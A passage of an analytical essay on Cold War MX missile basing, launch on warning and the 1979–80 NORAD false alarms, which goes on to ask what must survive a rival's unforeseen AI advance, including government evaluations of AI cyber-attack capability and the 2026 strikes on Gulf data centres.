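The United States also could not protect a small number of warheads cheaply. Soule and Davison estimated that enough shelters and missiles to keep 500 warheads safe would cost $31 billion, but that raising the number to 2,000 would cost only $10 billion more. The early shelters absorb the attack, and missiles start to survive in useful numbers only when the attacker runs short of warheads. OTA thought that if the Soviet Union had twice as many warheads available as there were shelters, the system would be worth little more than ordinary silos.

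### Concealment

All these calculations assume that the Soviet Union doesn't know where the 200 missiles are. If it did, it could aim two warheads at each and expect four or five missiles to survive. That attack would take 400 warheads instead of several thousand.

Partial knowledge would also be very damaging. OTA considered a sensor, hidden on the road through the middle of a cluster, that could detect whether a passing truck carried a real missile. This would reveal which half of the cluster to attack. If the Soviet Union hid one in every cluster of the 8,250-shelter system, about 22 missiles would survive the same 7,000 warheads, instead of 100.

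Many signs can reveal a missile's location, including the ground sinking under its weight, heat from its electrical equipment, radiation from its warheads and a disturbance in the local magnetic field. The magnetic signal would be more than a million times stronger at 100 feet than at two miles, and the public would be free to approach the fence around each shelter. The Air Force therefore planned decoys of about 500,000 pounds each, with the same weight, centre of gravity and magnetic properties as a missile in its launcher. Crews would have to follow the same steps at every shelter, whether they were delivering a missile or pretending to.

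OTA regarded this kind of concealment as a new technology that nobody could trust before full-scale tests. It found no physical reason why concealment should fail, but noted that the Air Force might not know if it had failed. Dozens of successful disguises would be useless if Soviet engineers found one signal that nobody had thought to hide. The Soviets would have doubts too, because an attack based on a mistaken reading of the decoys would waste their warheads and leave the missiles intact.

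### Active defence

The US Army proposed LoADS, a small radar and a set of nuclear-armed interceptors that would hide in one of the 23 shelters in each cluster. In an attack, the unit would break through the roof of its shelter and shoot down the first warhead heading for the shelter that held the missile.

Only the defenders would know which shelter to protect, so the attackers would have to send two warheads to every shelter to get one past the interceptors. OTA treated this as equivalent to doubling the number of shelters. On that basis, about 71 of the 200 missiles in the original plan would survive 7,000 warheads, compared with 17 without the defence. LoADS would add an estimated $10 billion to $15 billion to the cost, less than the price of enough extra shelters.

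An attacker could have countered the defence unit by finding it and attacking it first, so that it used up its interceptors protecting itself. The unit would have had to look exactly like both a missile and a decoy, and then work while nuclear weapons exploded about a mile away. Deploying it would also have required the United States to amend or leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. OTA was more doubtful about a proposed system for intercepting warheads in space, because the system's heat sensors might be unable to tell warheads from lightweight decoys.

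### Mobility

Greater accuracy is of little use against a moving missile, because the attacker has to find it or bombard the whole area where it might be. OTA considered a fleet of 75 wide-bodied aircraft, each carrying two missiles, that would wait at airfields in the central United States. Once they had taken off and scattered, the Soviet Union would have to bombard about a million square miles. But missiles from nearby submarines would arrive so quickly that the aircraft would need tactical warning and would have to take off at once. Keeping the aircraft permanently in the air would remove this weakness, but it would cost $80 billion to $100 billion, about twice as much as the original shelter scheme.

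Surface ships were a poorer choice because a Soviet fleet might be able to locate and follow them. Submarines combine mobility with concealment. OTA's design had 51 small submarines carrying four missiles each, with about 28 at sea at any time. In the chapter *Small Submarine Basing of MX*, OTA explains why a larger Soviet missile force would not help. If the Soviet Union acquired more explosive power to bombard the ocean, the submarines could spread out over a larger area. Fractionation, which divides a missile's payload among more warheads, would not threaten them either. To destroy the submarines, the Soviet Union would need to detect and track them, and OTA found no existing or foreseeable technology that could do so.

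### Endurance and common failure modes

The methods above help a force survive the first attack. Endurance is how long the surviving force can keep operating afterwards, and OTA found that it varies greatly.

| Basing option | Endurance after an attack | Weakness that could affect much of the force |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed shelters | Many months on low power | Discovery of a way to tell missiles from decoys |
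| Concealed shelters with LoADS | Depends on how fast the Soviet Union could find new targets; the defence might fail against a second attack | Discovery of a way to locate both the missiles and the defence units |
| Small submarines | One to four months before returning for supplies | A breakthrough in submarine detection, which might also expose the larger Trident and Poseidon missile submarines |
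| Aircraft | Five to eight hours, if the Soviet Union destroyed the airfields where they could refuel | Late or missing warning, which would also disable the bombers |

Launching the missiles from silos before the attack landed was the fifth feasible option, and it offered no endurance at all.

Because the aircraft could stay up for only a few hours, a president would be under pressure to launch their missiles before the fuel ran out. More airfields would help, but the Soviet Union could target those too. The continental United States has room for 4,600 airfields spaced 25 miles apart, and OTA expected the Soviet arsenal to grow past that number.

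The last column of the table lists common failure modes, in which one weakness disables several supposedly separate protections at once. These are the main limit on what diversity can achieve. The United States had long kept bombers, land-based missiles and submarines as its strategic forces. This mixture did not, according to OTA, arise from a conscious policy, but it meant that a Soviet advance against one kind of force would leave the others able to retaliate.

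Suppose each of three forces has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance of some event that disables them all, such as the loss of the communications they share, the chance of losing everything is at least ten times as high. A fourth force would hardly reduce that chance unless it could survive the same event.

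An MX on an aircraft would therefore have added less diversity than it seemed to, because it would have needed the same timely warning as the bombers. The diversity that small submarines would have added is harder to judge. *Small Submarine Basing of MX* points out that small, slow boats would give off different signals from large, fast ones, and that hunting many boats is a different problem from hunting a few. A detection method that worked against Trident might therefore not work against them. But OTA admitted that nobody could say how much these differences would protect against a breakthrough of an unknown kind.

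Small submarines had a clearer advantage in a limited exchange. A submarine that fires a missile may reveal its position and allow the enemy to sink it, and losing a boat with three missiles left is easier to bear than losing one with twenty.

### Deciding the size before the evidence

The shelters would take most of a decade to build, and the number needed depended on how many warheads the Soviet Union would have by then. At the planned rate of about 1,200 a year, the Air Force would finish 4,600 shelters in 1989. At the same rate, it would not reach 8,250 until 1992, when that might be too few.

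OTA reported that builders could work faster, finishing 2,000 shelters a year, if the government spent an extra $400 million at the outset on such things as cement factories. Construction starting in 1986 would then produce the required number some time in 1991. But the government would have to choose the faster rate by 1983, or 1984 at the latest, and OTA doubted that the government would by then have a reliable estimate of the Soviet force in 1990. Building 4,600 shelters first and expanding later would leave the missiles exposed until the mid-1990s.

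Better intelligence would have helped only partly, because Soviet leaders might not yet have made some of the decisions that mattered. OTA therefore extended the trends of the 1970s. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have 6,000 to 7,000 warheads available to attack the MX in 1990, 11,000 to 12,000 in 1995 and perhaps 15,000 or more in 2000. OTA acknowledged that the Soviet Union might instead spend the money protecting its own missiles, which the accurate MX would threaten.

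The American decision could also influence the Soviet one. The Soviet Union might respond to a slow programme by building enough warheads to overwhelm it, but might see no point in trying to overwhelm a large, fast one. The extra shelters would then be unnecessary, but the United States would probably realise this only after paying for them.

Soule and Davison estimated that 5,500 extra shelters, costing up to $14 billion, would let the system absorb 4,500 more Soviet warheads than expected. The Soviet Union could stockpile missiles outside silos, where satellites would not see them, and might find a way to launch them. Soule and Davison thought permanent, verifiable limits on missiles would make the required size of the system much more certain. The proposed SALT II agreement set some limits on deployed missiles but did not restrict stockpiles, and it would expire at the end of 1985, years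 before the shelters were complete.

President Ronald Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981. A system sized for OTA's estimate for 1995 would still have been under construction when the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991. That does not make the estimate unreasonable for 1981, but it shows how far ahead planners had to commit.

Submarines would have avoided part of this problem. Their number did not have to rise with the Soviet warhead count, and the first boats would be hard to find as soon as they went to sea, whereas the first shelters would protect nothing until thousands more were built. But the first boat was unlikely to be ready before 1990, the Navy would probably need three shipyards that were not then building submarines, and the investment depended on detection technology staying poor for the life of the fleet. Both shelters and submarines could survive without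 tactical warning, but before construction began, planners had to make a long-range estimate of Soviet warhead numbers for shelters or Soviet detection technology for submarines.

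## Riding out an attack or launching on warning

Launching on warning would have spared American planners much of this forecasting. If the MX missiles left their silos before an attack arrived, it would hardly matter whether 3,000 or 12,000 Soviet warheads were coming. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) listed launching on warning as one of five feasible ways of basing the missile. The missiles could go into existing silos, so the new spending would be on sensors, command posts and communications. OTA thought this option could cost $20 billion less than the alternatives, which started at roughly $40 billion each.

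OTA and the American war plan both called the method "launch under attack." The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not distinguish it from "launch on warning," but the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, sometimes used "launch under attack" only for a launch after the attack had been confirmed.

### The argument for launching

A first strike against silos makes sense only if the missiles are still inside when the warheads arrive. A Soviet planner who suspected they would not be had to consider that his warheads might hit empty silos while hundreds of American missiles flew toward the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive (2019) has published papers in which American officials discussed this idea. In 1970 Harold Brown, a physicist on the American arms-control delegation, wrote that an ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos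 "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition.

Brown wanted the ability to launch on warning but did not necessarily want it as a doctrine. Soviet doubt about whether the United States would launch could be enough to deter an attack, even if no president would ever give the order. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Moscow uncertain. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage" to look irrational on the subject.

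OTA looked for ways the Soviet Union might defeat such a system and found no easy ones. Missiles fired at warning satellites in very high orbits would take about 18 hours to arrive, so the attempt would itself be a warning. Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the silos to destroy the American missiles as they rose, a tactic called pindown. That would require hundreds of megatons a minute for perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, and OTA thought it unattractive if not impossible.

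OTA also doubted that a president who waited would know much more. Even a small attack would disrupt communications, and the sensor reports from the first few minutes might be the most complete information available for a long time. This is a good reason not to expect calm deliberation after a nuclear strike, but it concerns the attack's size and purpose. Waiting half an hour would establish whether there had been an attack at all, which is what a president needs to know when a warning might be false.

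The argument for launching also assumes that the country badly needs the missiles in its silos. In 1975, a RAND team led by Carl Builder favoured developing the ability to launch on warning, for its deterrent value, but did not think the survival of land-based missiles important enough to rest on "such an awesome commitment". As long as American submarines were safe, the Soviet Union could destroy every silo and still face retaliation. Launching on warning would become much more valuable if the submarines became easy to find.

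### The argument for waiting

If the president waits during a real attack, the country may lose most of its silo-based missiles but keeps its submarines at sea, whereas launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Because nobody can recall a missile, the National Security Council planners of July 1960 thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would let anyone launch one solely on information from a warning system.

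Launching early would not protect anyone at home from the warheads already in flight. At best it would destroy weapons that the Soviet Union had not yet fired, and the silos used in the attack would be empty by then.

The president would also have very little time to decide. In OTA's account, satellites would count the Soviet launches almost at once, but radars and aircraft could not identify which targets were in danger until about 15 minutes into a 30-minute flight. The launch order would have to reach the missile crews a few minutes before the first impact. That leaves the president 5 to 10 minutes to decide with the radar and aircraft information, or 20 at most if he acts without it. If submarines fired at Washington, he might have no time, because their missiles could arrive in 5 to 10 minutes.

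Experts disagreed even about how long crews needed to carry out a launch order. In the early 1970s, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas allowed 11 minutes for crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute it. Bruce Blair, who served on such a crew and later became the best-known critic of launch on warning, says it took three minutes at most. Pentagon analysts who studied the option in 1978 granted that a president could decide within a few minutes, but wrote that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

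Riding out an attack assumes that enough weapons will survive, along with somebody to order their use. Ensuring that survival made the shelters and submarines expensive. Riding out could also weaken deterrence, because an enemy who knew that the United States would always wait could plan on hitting the missiles before they were launched. Builder's team tried to avoid this problem by building the capability to launch on warning without declaring it, since they expected an open declaration to meet fierce opposition.

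### How the option entered the war plan

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had assured a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes' warning was enough to launch missiles, seems to have been appalled by the idea of doing so. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, once told him that a proposed warning satellite called MIDAS would make launch on warning possible. A witness later recalled that McNamara was "furious". He told Schriever that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and John F. Kennedy was president, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. (The Minuteman was then the new American land-based missile, and McNamara eventually settled on 1,000.)

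This is one person's memory of an argument, but McNamara's decisions are consistent with it. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. His 1961 letter had addressed whether a launch was physically possible, and he could believe it was possible while ruling it out as policy.

Military planners came to like launching on warning more than their civilian superiors did. In 1968 the Strategic Air Command's planners called "a fire on warning doctrine" the best military answer to pindown, though they recognised that it was politically unacceptable. The next year, senators who opposed missile defences, among them Albert Gore Sr., apparently suggested launching on warning as another way to save the Minuteman missiles.

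The Nixon White House wanted to dismiss the suggestion as "dangerous and irresponsible", and Lawrence Lynn, a staff analyst, collected figures for Kissinger to use with newspaper columnists. Half the initial reports from one existing radar, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere, were false. The new warning satellites might produce only one false alarm a year, and Lynn saw that some people would find this reassuring.

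By the late 1970s Soviet missiles were accurate enough to threaten the silos, and Brown had become secretary of defense. He supported adding launch under attack to the war plan. A targeting review that he had begun to put into effect recommended it only as "an interim measure", not as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. This fit the limited claims Brown had made for the idea in 1970. The review called for the option to be ready in 1981 or 1982, with a broad set of military targets. Planners put a version using only Minuteman missiles into the war plan on 1 October 1979.

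William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House staff, read the new plan that autumn and called the option unwise. He did not think American sensors were good enough for a president to know that the silos were under attack. The targets were also poor, consisting of "empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets". And if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions might destroy many of the warheads that followed. Odom wanted his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have Brown withdraw the option. His memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

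Odom's second objection is the strongest one against launching on warning. Launching missiles before they can be destroyed achieves little if they then hit empty silos, and an attacker who knew the target list would have less to fear. His doubts about the sensors look harsher in retrospect, because within weeks the sensors helped expose a large false alarm.

Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear weapons policy made the uncertainty a formal aim. The United States would not "rely on" launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it wanted Soviet planners to have "strong uncertainty" about what it would do. Bombers, which could turn back, would take off on warning. During the 1980s the Minuteman-only option grew to include bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

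Ambiguity about launching on warning has fewer drawbacks than a promise to do it or a promise not to, but it still carries risks. Soviet leaders would take the threat seriously only if the missiles could launch within minutes, so the United States had to keep them ready and train crews to launch them quickly, which also created the conditions for an accident. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the 1970 arms talks, thought that Soviet uncertainty might have "some deterrent value" but that a mistaken belief about American policy would bring more danger than benefit.

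### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The data came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that processes missile warnings inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives six minutes.

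Officers caught the error because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Newspapers said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software simulating an attack had somehow got onto the live displays. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the precise failure "could not be replicated" and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

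In a famous account of that night, Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told of 250 missiles, then of 2,200, and was a minute from calling President Carter when the all-clear came. Gates heard the story second-hand, and neither number matches the 1,400 on the screens, so it is safer not to rely on it.

The next large alarm, on 3 June 1980, is better documented because two senators investigated it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). At about 2:26 a.m., a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles.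 A little later, the Pentagon's command centre also began to receive warnings of submarine-launched missiles.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent circuit in equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To test the lines, NORAD continually sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see this because it had no display of what it was sending.

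Within minutes, all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the pattern made no sense as an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alert recurred. Bomber crews returned to their aircraft and started their engines. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers handled the alert without the conference of senior commanders they had called on 3 June. Both June alerts lasted about three minutes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*.

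Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' errors. Their evidence supports this, since nobody had ever convened the final kind of conference, which includes the president. Brown also relied on people. He told Carter to expect another false alert some day, but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of any irretrievable action.

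The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing that officers might have been more nervous if a false alert had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines near the Kuril Islands launched four missiles in an exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. If the NORAD circuit had failed that day, officers would have checked the sensors and found real missiles.

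The two senators also worried that staff who had just spent several minutes investigating meaningless data might not recognise a genuine attack that followed. Other countries can also see an alert. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A Pentagon official, asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

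NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending. It also moved software testing to a separate building, which GAO, the auditor for Congress, expected to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). The Strategic Air Command told duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. By 1985 the network also had redundant systems, but GAO (1985) found that it still used incompatible computers.

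### What an alarm is worth

Lynn's figure of one false alarm a year sounds tolerable, but its meaning depends on how often real attacks happen. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm a year. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is true:

P(attack | alarm) = P(true alarm) ÷ [P(true alarm) + P(false alarm)]

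On any day, the chance of a true alarm is 0.99 × 0.00001, or 0.0000099, and the chance of a false one is 1/365, or about 0.0027. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 0.0036, so an alarm is true about 0.4 per cent of the time. Even a sensor this good would give about 277 false alarms for every real attack it reported. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the daily probability of a nuclear attack.

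A second sensor can change this greatly, which is why the American system checks its infrared satellites against radars. If the second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and its false alarms are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm in the same ten-minute period about once in 50,000 years. An alarm from both is then almost certainly real.

That conclusion no longer holds if the sensors share some errors. Suppose that one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in a computer that handles their data. Both would then give a false alarm at the same time once every ten years, far more often than any attack would occur.

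| Evidence of attack | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.4% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 99.5% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 26% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 3.5% |
| One sensor, on a day when the chance of attack is 1 in 100 | 78% |

The McDonnell Douglas analysts had called the chance of simultaneous false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". They may have been right about the sensors, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers and message equipment between the sensors and the people. According to OTA, electronic faults tend to be random and so look unlike an attack, whereas people make structured errors that can resemble one, such as loading a simulated attack into a live computer.

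In June 1980, the command posts could independently check NORAD's messages against data they received directly from the satellites and from the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles. They received no direct data from the radars watching for land-based missiles, which sent their data only to NORAD.

A second, independent sensor costs money, and waiting for it takes time. Radar detects a missile minutes after a satellite does, so a president who insists on confirmation from both has less of an already short time to decide. Requiring both also misses slightly more attacks. If each sensor misses 1 per cent and their failures are independent, the two together miss about 2 per cent.

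Critics worry most about the case in the last row of the table. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. An alarm they would have dismissed in quiet times would then look probably true, even though the sensor is no better than before. Paul Nitze, a longtime official with hawkish views, had this kind of situation in mind when he said that launching on warning during a "time of intense crisis" was "inexcusably dangerous". The same arithmetic applies to other drastic steps taken on a warning, including action against a rival's AI project.

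### Who gives the order

In 1981 Pentagon analysts found that the United States had poor prospects of carrying out a launch under attack, whether the attack came as a surprise or when American forces were already on high alert. In the high-alert case, Soviet strikes on command and communications centres might begin 3.5 minutes after the first submarine-launched missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The analysts rated the chance of assured execution "extremely low".

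A strike could kill the president and destroy the transmitters before the missiles can be launched. This counts against relying on launch on warning, but it is also a problem for ride-out, because the same strike may prevent anyone from ordering retaliation afterwards. Ride-out has the advantage of giving the survivors more time to find a successor and restore contact, provided that the weapons last.

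OTA described how a government could prepare for an attack on its leaders. The government could accept that launch under attack would fail in that case and rely on other forces to retaliate. The president could choose responses in advance, and officers in airborne command posts would carry them out unless he stopped them. The instructions could be in code so that the officers would not know what they were executing. Or the president could delegate the decision itself. OTA refused to choose among these options because each trades a president's control against the certainty of retaliation.

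Britain has no need to launch on warning because it keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol and has no land-based nuclear missiles to lose. Each new prime minister writes identical letters of instruction to the four submarine commanders, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The navy keeps the letters in safes on board and destroys them unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to published accounts, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces.

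Britain's letters of last resort allow a decision the prime minister made calmly, months or years before, to be carried out after the prime minister's death. Because an enemy has to guess what the letters say, one that forbids retaliation deters as well as any other while it stays sealed. The hard part is for the submarine commander to establish from under the sea that the government no longer exists, since radio silence could have other causes.

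The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system in the 1980s for the same purpose, because it feared an American strike on its leadership. If contact with the leaders had stopped and nuclear weapons were exploding, among other conditions, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire special rockets that would, in flight, broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy that so much depended on so few people and so much automation.

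Perimeter nevertheless gave leaders one reason to wait. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful radar report. The system must still recognise a nuclear attack correctly, so false alarms remain a problem, but they arise later, when more information is available. It is hard to know whether Soviet leaders used Perimeter this way, since the Russian records remain closed.

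The available evidence suggests that Soviet planners gradually moved towards launching faster. Around 1970 they regarded retaliation after an attack as a real option and doubted that their warning systems were good enough to let them launch sooner. By the late 1970s, American intelligence believed that up to 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. The National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia now plans to launch on warning.

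### China's change of course

China went without launch on warning for decades. After its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it built a small force meant to retaliate after an attack, perhaps hours or days later. It generally stored warheads separately from missiles in peacetime, and its older missiles needed fuelling before launch. It had no satellites that could detect a launch. China relied on tunnels, mobile launchers and the chance that an attacker would not find everything.

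China's posture depended on a handful of surviving weapons being enough to deter an enemy, which Wohlstetter had refused to assume. China was never attacked with nuclear weapons, but this does not prove that the posture deterred anyone, since its enemies may not have wanted to attack.

China's posture appears to be changing. In its 2022 report on Chinese military power, the US Defense Department said that Chinese missile forces had since 2017 been exercising what the Chinese armed forces call "early warning counterstrike". The department considered this broadly similar to American and Russian launch on warning. In 2021, independent researchers found three large new silo fields, with about 300 silos in total, in satellite photographs. In its December 2025 report, the department judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into these silos.

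These are the estimates of a rival government, and China has not published such a posture. The silos alone do not prove that it has one, because China could instead move a smaller number of missiles among them, as the Carter administration planned to do with the MX. But new warning satellites and rapid-launch exercises are hard to explain if China only means to hide its missiles. China's pledge not to strike first does not rule out launching on warning, because the attack would already have begun if the warning was correct.

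The change gives China the protection Brown described in 1970 and the problem Lynn described in 1969. China's warning network is new, and outsiders know little about its false alarms. The American system had been running for about two decades when a faulty 46-cent circuit caused a false alarm that sent bomber crews to their aircraft.

### The American position and its defenders

American presidents have criticized this posture more often than they have changed it. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many missiles ready to fire might carry "unacceptable risks" of an accidental or unauthorized launch, according to the National Security Archive. In 2013 Barack Obama judged that a surprise disarming strike had become very unlikely. He told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack but to keep the ability to do it, and the Minuteman missiles stayed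 ready to launch throughout both presidencies.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review took much the same position as Reagan's directive. It said the United States can launch during a nuclear attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces are meant to withstand a first strike. The review also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

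Officials who defend the arrangement reject the phrase "hair-trigger alert". They point to the layers of control between a warning and a launch, and to the practice of aiming the missiles at the open ocean day to day so that an accidental launch would be less likely to hit a country. Those measures guard against accidental and unauthorised launches, but not against an authorised launch based on a false warning, the danger that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 illustrate.

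The more serious reply is that if the United States made its missiles slower to launch, for example by removing parts, it would want to put the parts back in a crisis. An adversary who saw this might attack before the work was finished. The Obama administration made this argument in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. The argument is a good reason for caution about physical changes to the missiles, but a weaker one for planning to use them within minutes, because a president can keep a missile ready and still decide to wait.

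Whether launch on warning is worth its risk now depends on about 400 Minuteman missiles, each normally carrying one warhead. To destroy them in their silos, an attacker would want to aim two warheads at each, or about 800 in total, more than half of what the New START treaty allowed Russia to deploy before it expired in February 2026. The attack would not touch the American submarines at sea. The silos force an enemy to contemplate so large an attack, which defenders of prompt launch say is their purpose. The silos do this whether or not the missiles can launch in time, so the case for launch on warning depends on how much extra doubt it creates in an attacker's mind.

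## What would have to keep working after an unforeseen AI advance

Launching on warning requires a launch that sensors can detect. A rival's AI advance may give no comparable signal, so a plan that works without warning has to start from ride-out (absorbing an attack before retaliating). Nuclear planners knew that enough weapons to retaliate and somebody able to order their use had to survive. What has to survive an AI advance depends on how the rival uses it.

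A rival state that made an unforeseen AI advance could use a new cyber capability to attack a country's essential services, such as electricity, hospitals and payments. It could steal the country's leading AI models, or sabotage them and the data centres that run them. Or its armed forces could gain a sudden advantage through better weapons, sensors or planning.

| Danger | What must survive | Response |
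|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | A minimum of power, water, medical care and payments | Isolate and restore the damaged systems, then decide whether to retaliate |
| Sabotage of models and data centres | Clean copies of the model weights, computers to run them and staff who can restore them | Move the work to other sites |
| Theft of model weights | Nothing is missing, so survival does not help | Prepare for the rival to use the model |
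| Sudden military advantage | Some means of resisting or hurting the rival that its advance does not cancel | Use or threaten that means while trying to catch up |

Protecting essential services is mainly deterrence by denial. A hospital needs to be able to treat patients while its computers are down, not to strike back, and an attacker who expects it to manage has much less reason to attack. The fallback can be crude, such as paper records, cash or engineers who can run a power station by hand.

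Theft and sabotage need separate plans. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner has lost nothing that a backup could restore. The best protection is to prevent the copying, but if that fails, the government has to treat the stolen model like any other new capability a rival gains and repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Backups are useful after sabotage, as a spare airfield is after a bombing. But if someone has secretly tampered with a model for months, recent backups will contain the damage too, and only a copy from before the tampering will be clean.

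*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the military danger into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation. Under this scheme, a severe enough attack on essential services is itself a sudden military advantage, so the rows of the table overlap.

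An advantage might come from better foresight rather than a new weapon. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers software that can predict the consequences of a decision several steps ahead. Suppose a way of reorganising an army's supplies looks sound for six decisions and fails at the seventh. A staff whose software predicts six decisions ahead will adopt it, and a rival whose software predicts seven can deliberately set up the failure. One extra step of foresight would then give the rival new options without producing anything a satellite could photograph.

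Armed forces adapt slowly to surprises of this sort. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They think it safer to have many different means of attack ready, including some the United States has developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. They admit this might start an arms race.

### A simulated network attack

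Of these dangers, the cyberattack has the best public measurements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, announced by the American company Anthropic in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

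Further results followed within weeks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did in three. The newer Mythos also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never managed. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six between Mythos versions is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions would produce a gap like that more than one time in ten. The industrial result is more worrying for essential services, because power stations and waterworks depend on such control systems.

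The simulation was easier than a real attack. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for doing things that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A national grid operator ought to be well defended, but many of its suppliers are probably small and weakly defended.

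The speed of change is itself a problem. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the older figure implies tasks 2.8 times as long, and the newer one 5.9 times as long. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend. The planners of the MX shelters had the same difficulty with Soviet warhead numbers, but they were forecasting a decade ahead, whereas AISI had to revise its estimate after three months.

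These tests are most useful to planners as a minimum estimate of the capabilities they could face without warning. The tests measure models that companies have announced and allowed a government to examine. A rival's secret system could be more capable than these models, and it would be rash to plan for a less capable one.

### The Gulf data centres

The first large test of how data centres survive an attack came in March 2026. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. Drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), these are thought to be the first deliberate air strikes on data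 centres in any war.

The buildings mostly served ordinary customers, and several large banks and the region's main ride-hailing app had outages. The US military also uses AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. An Iranian news agency claimed that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because such centres supported its enemies. AWS would not comment, and Kahn says it is not known whether the strikes affected any military work.

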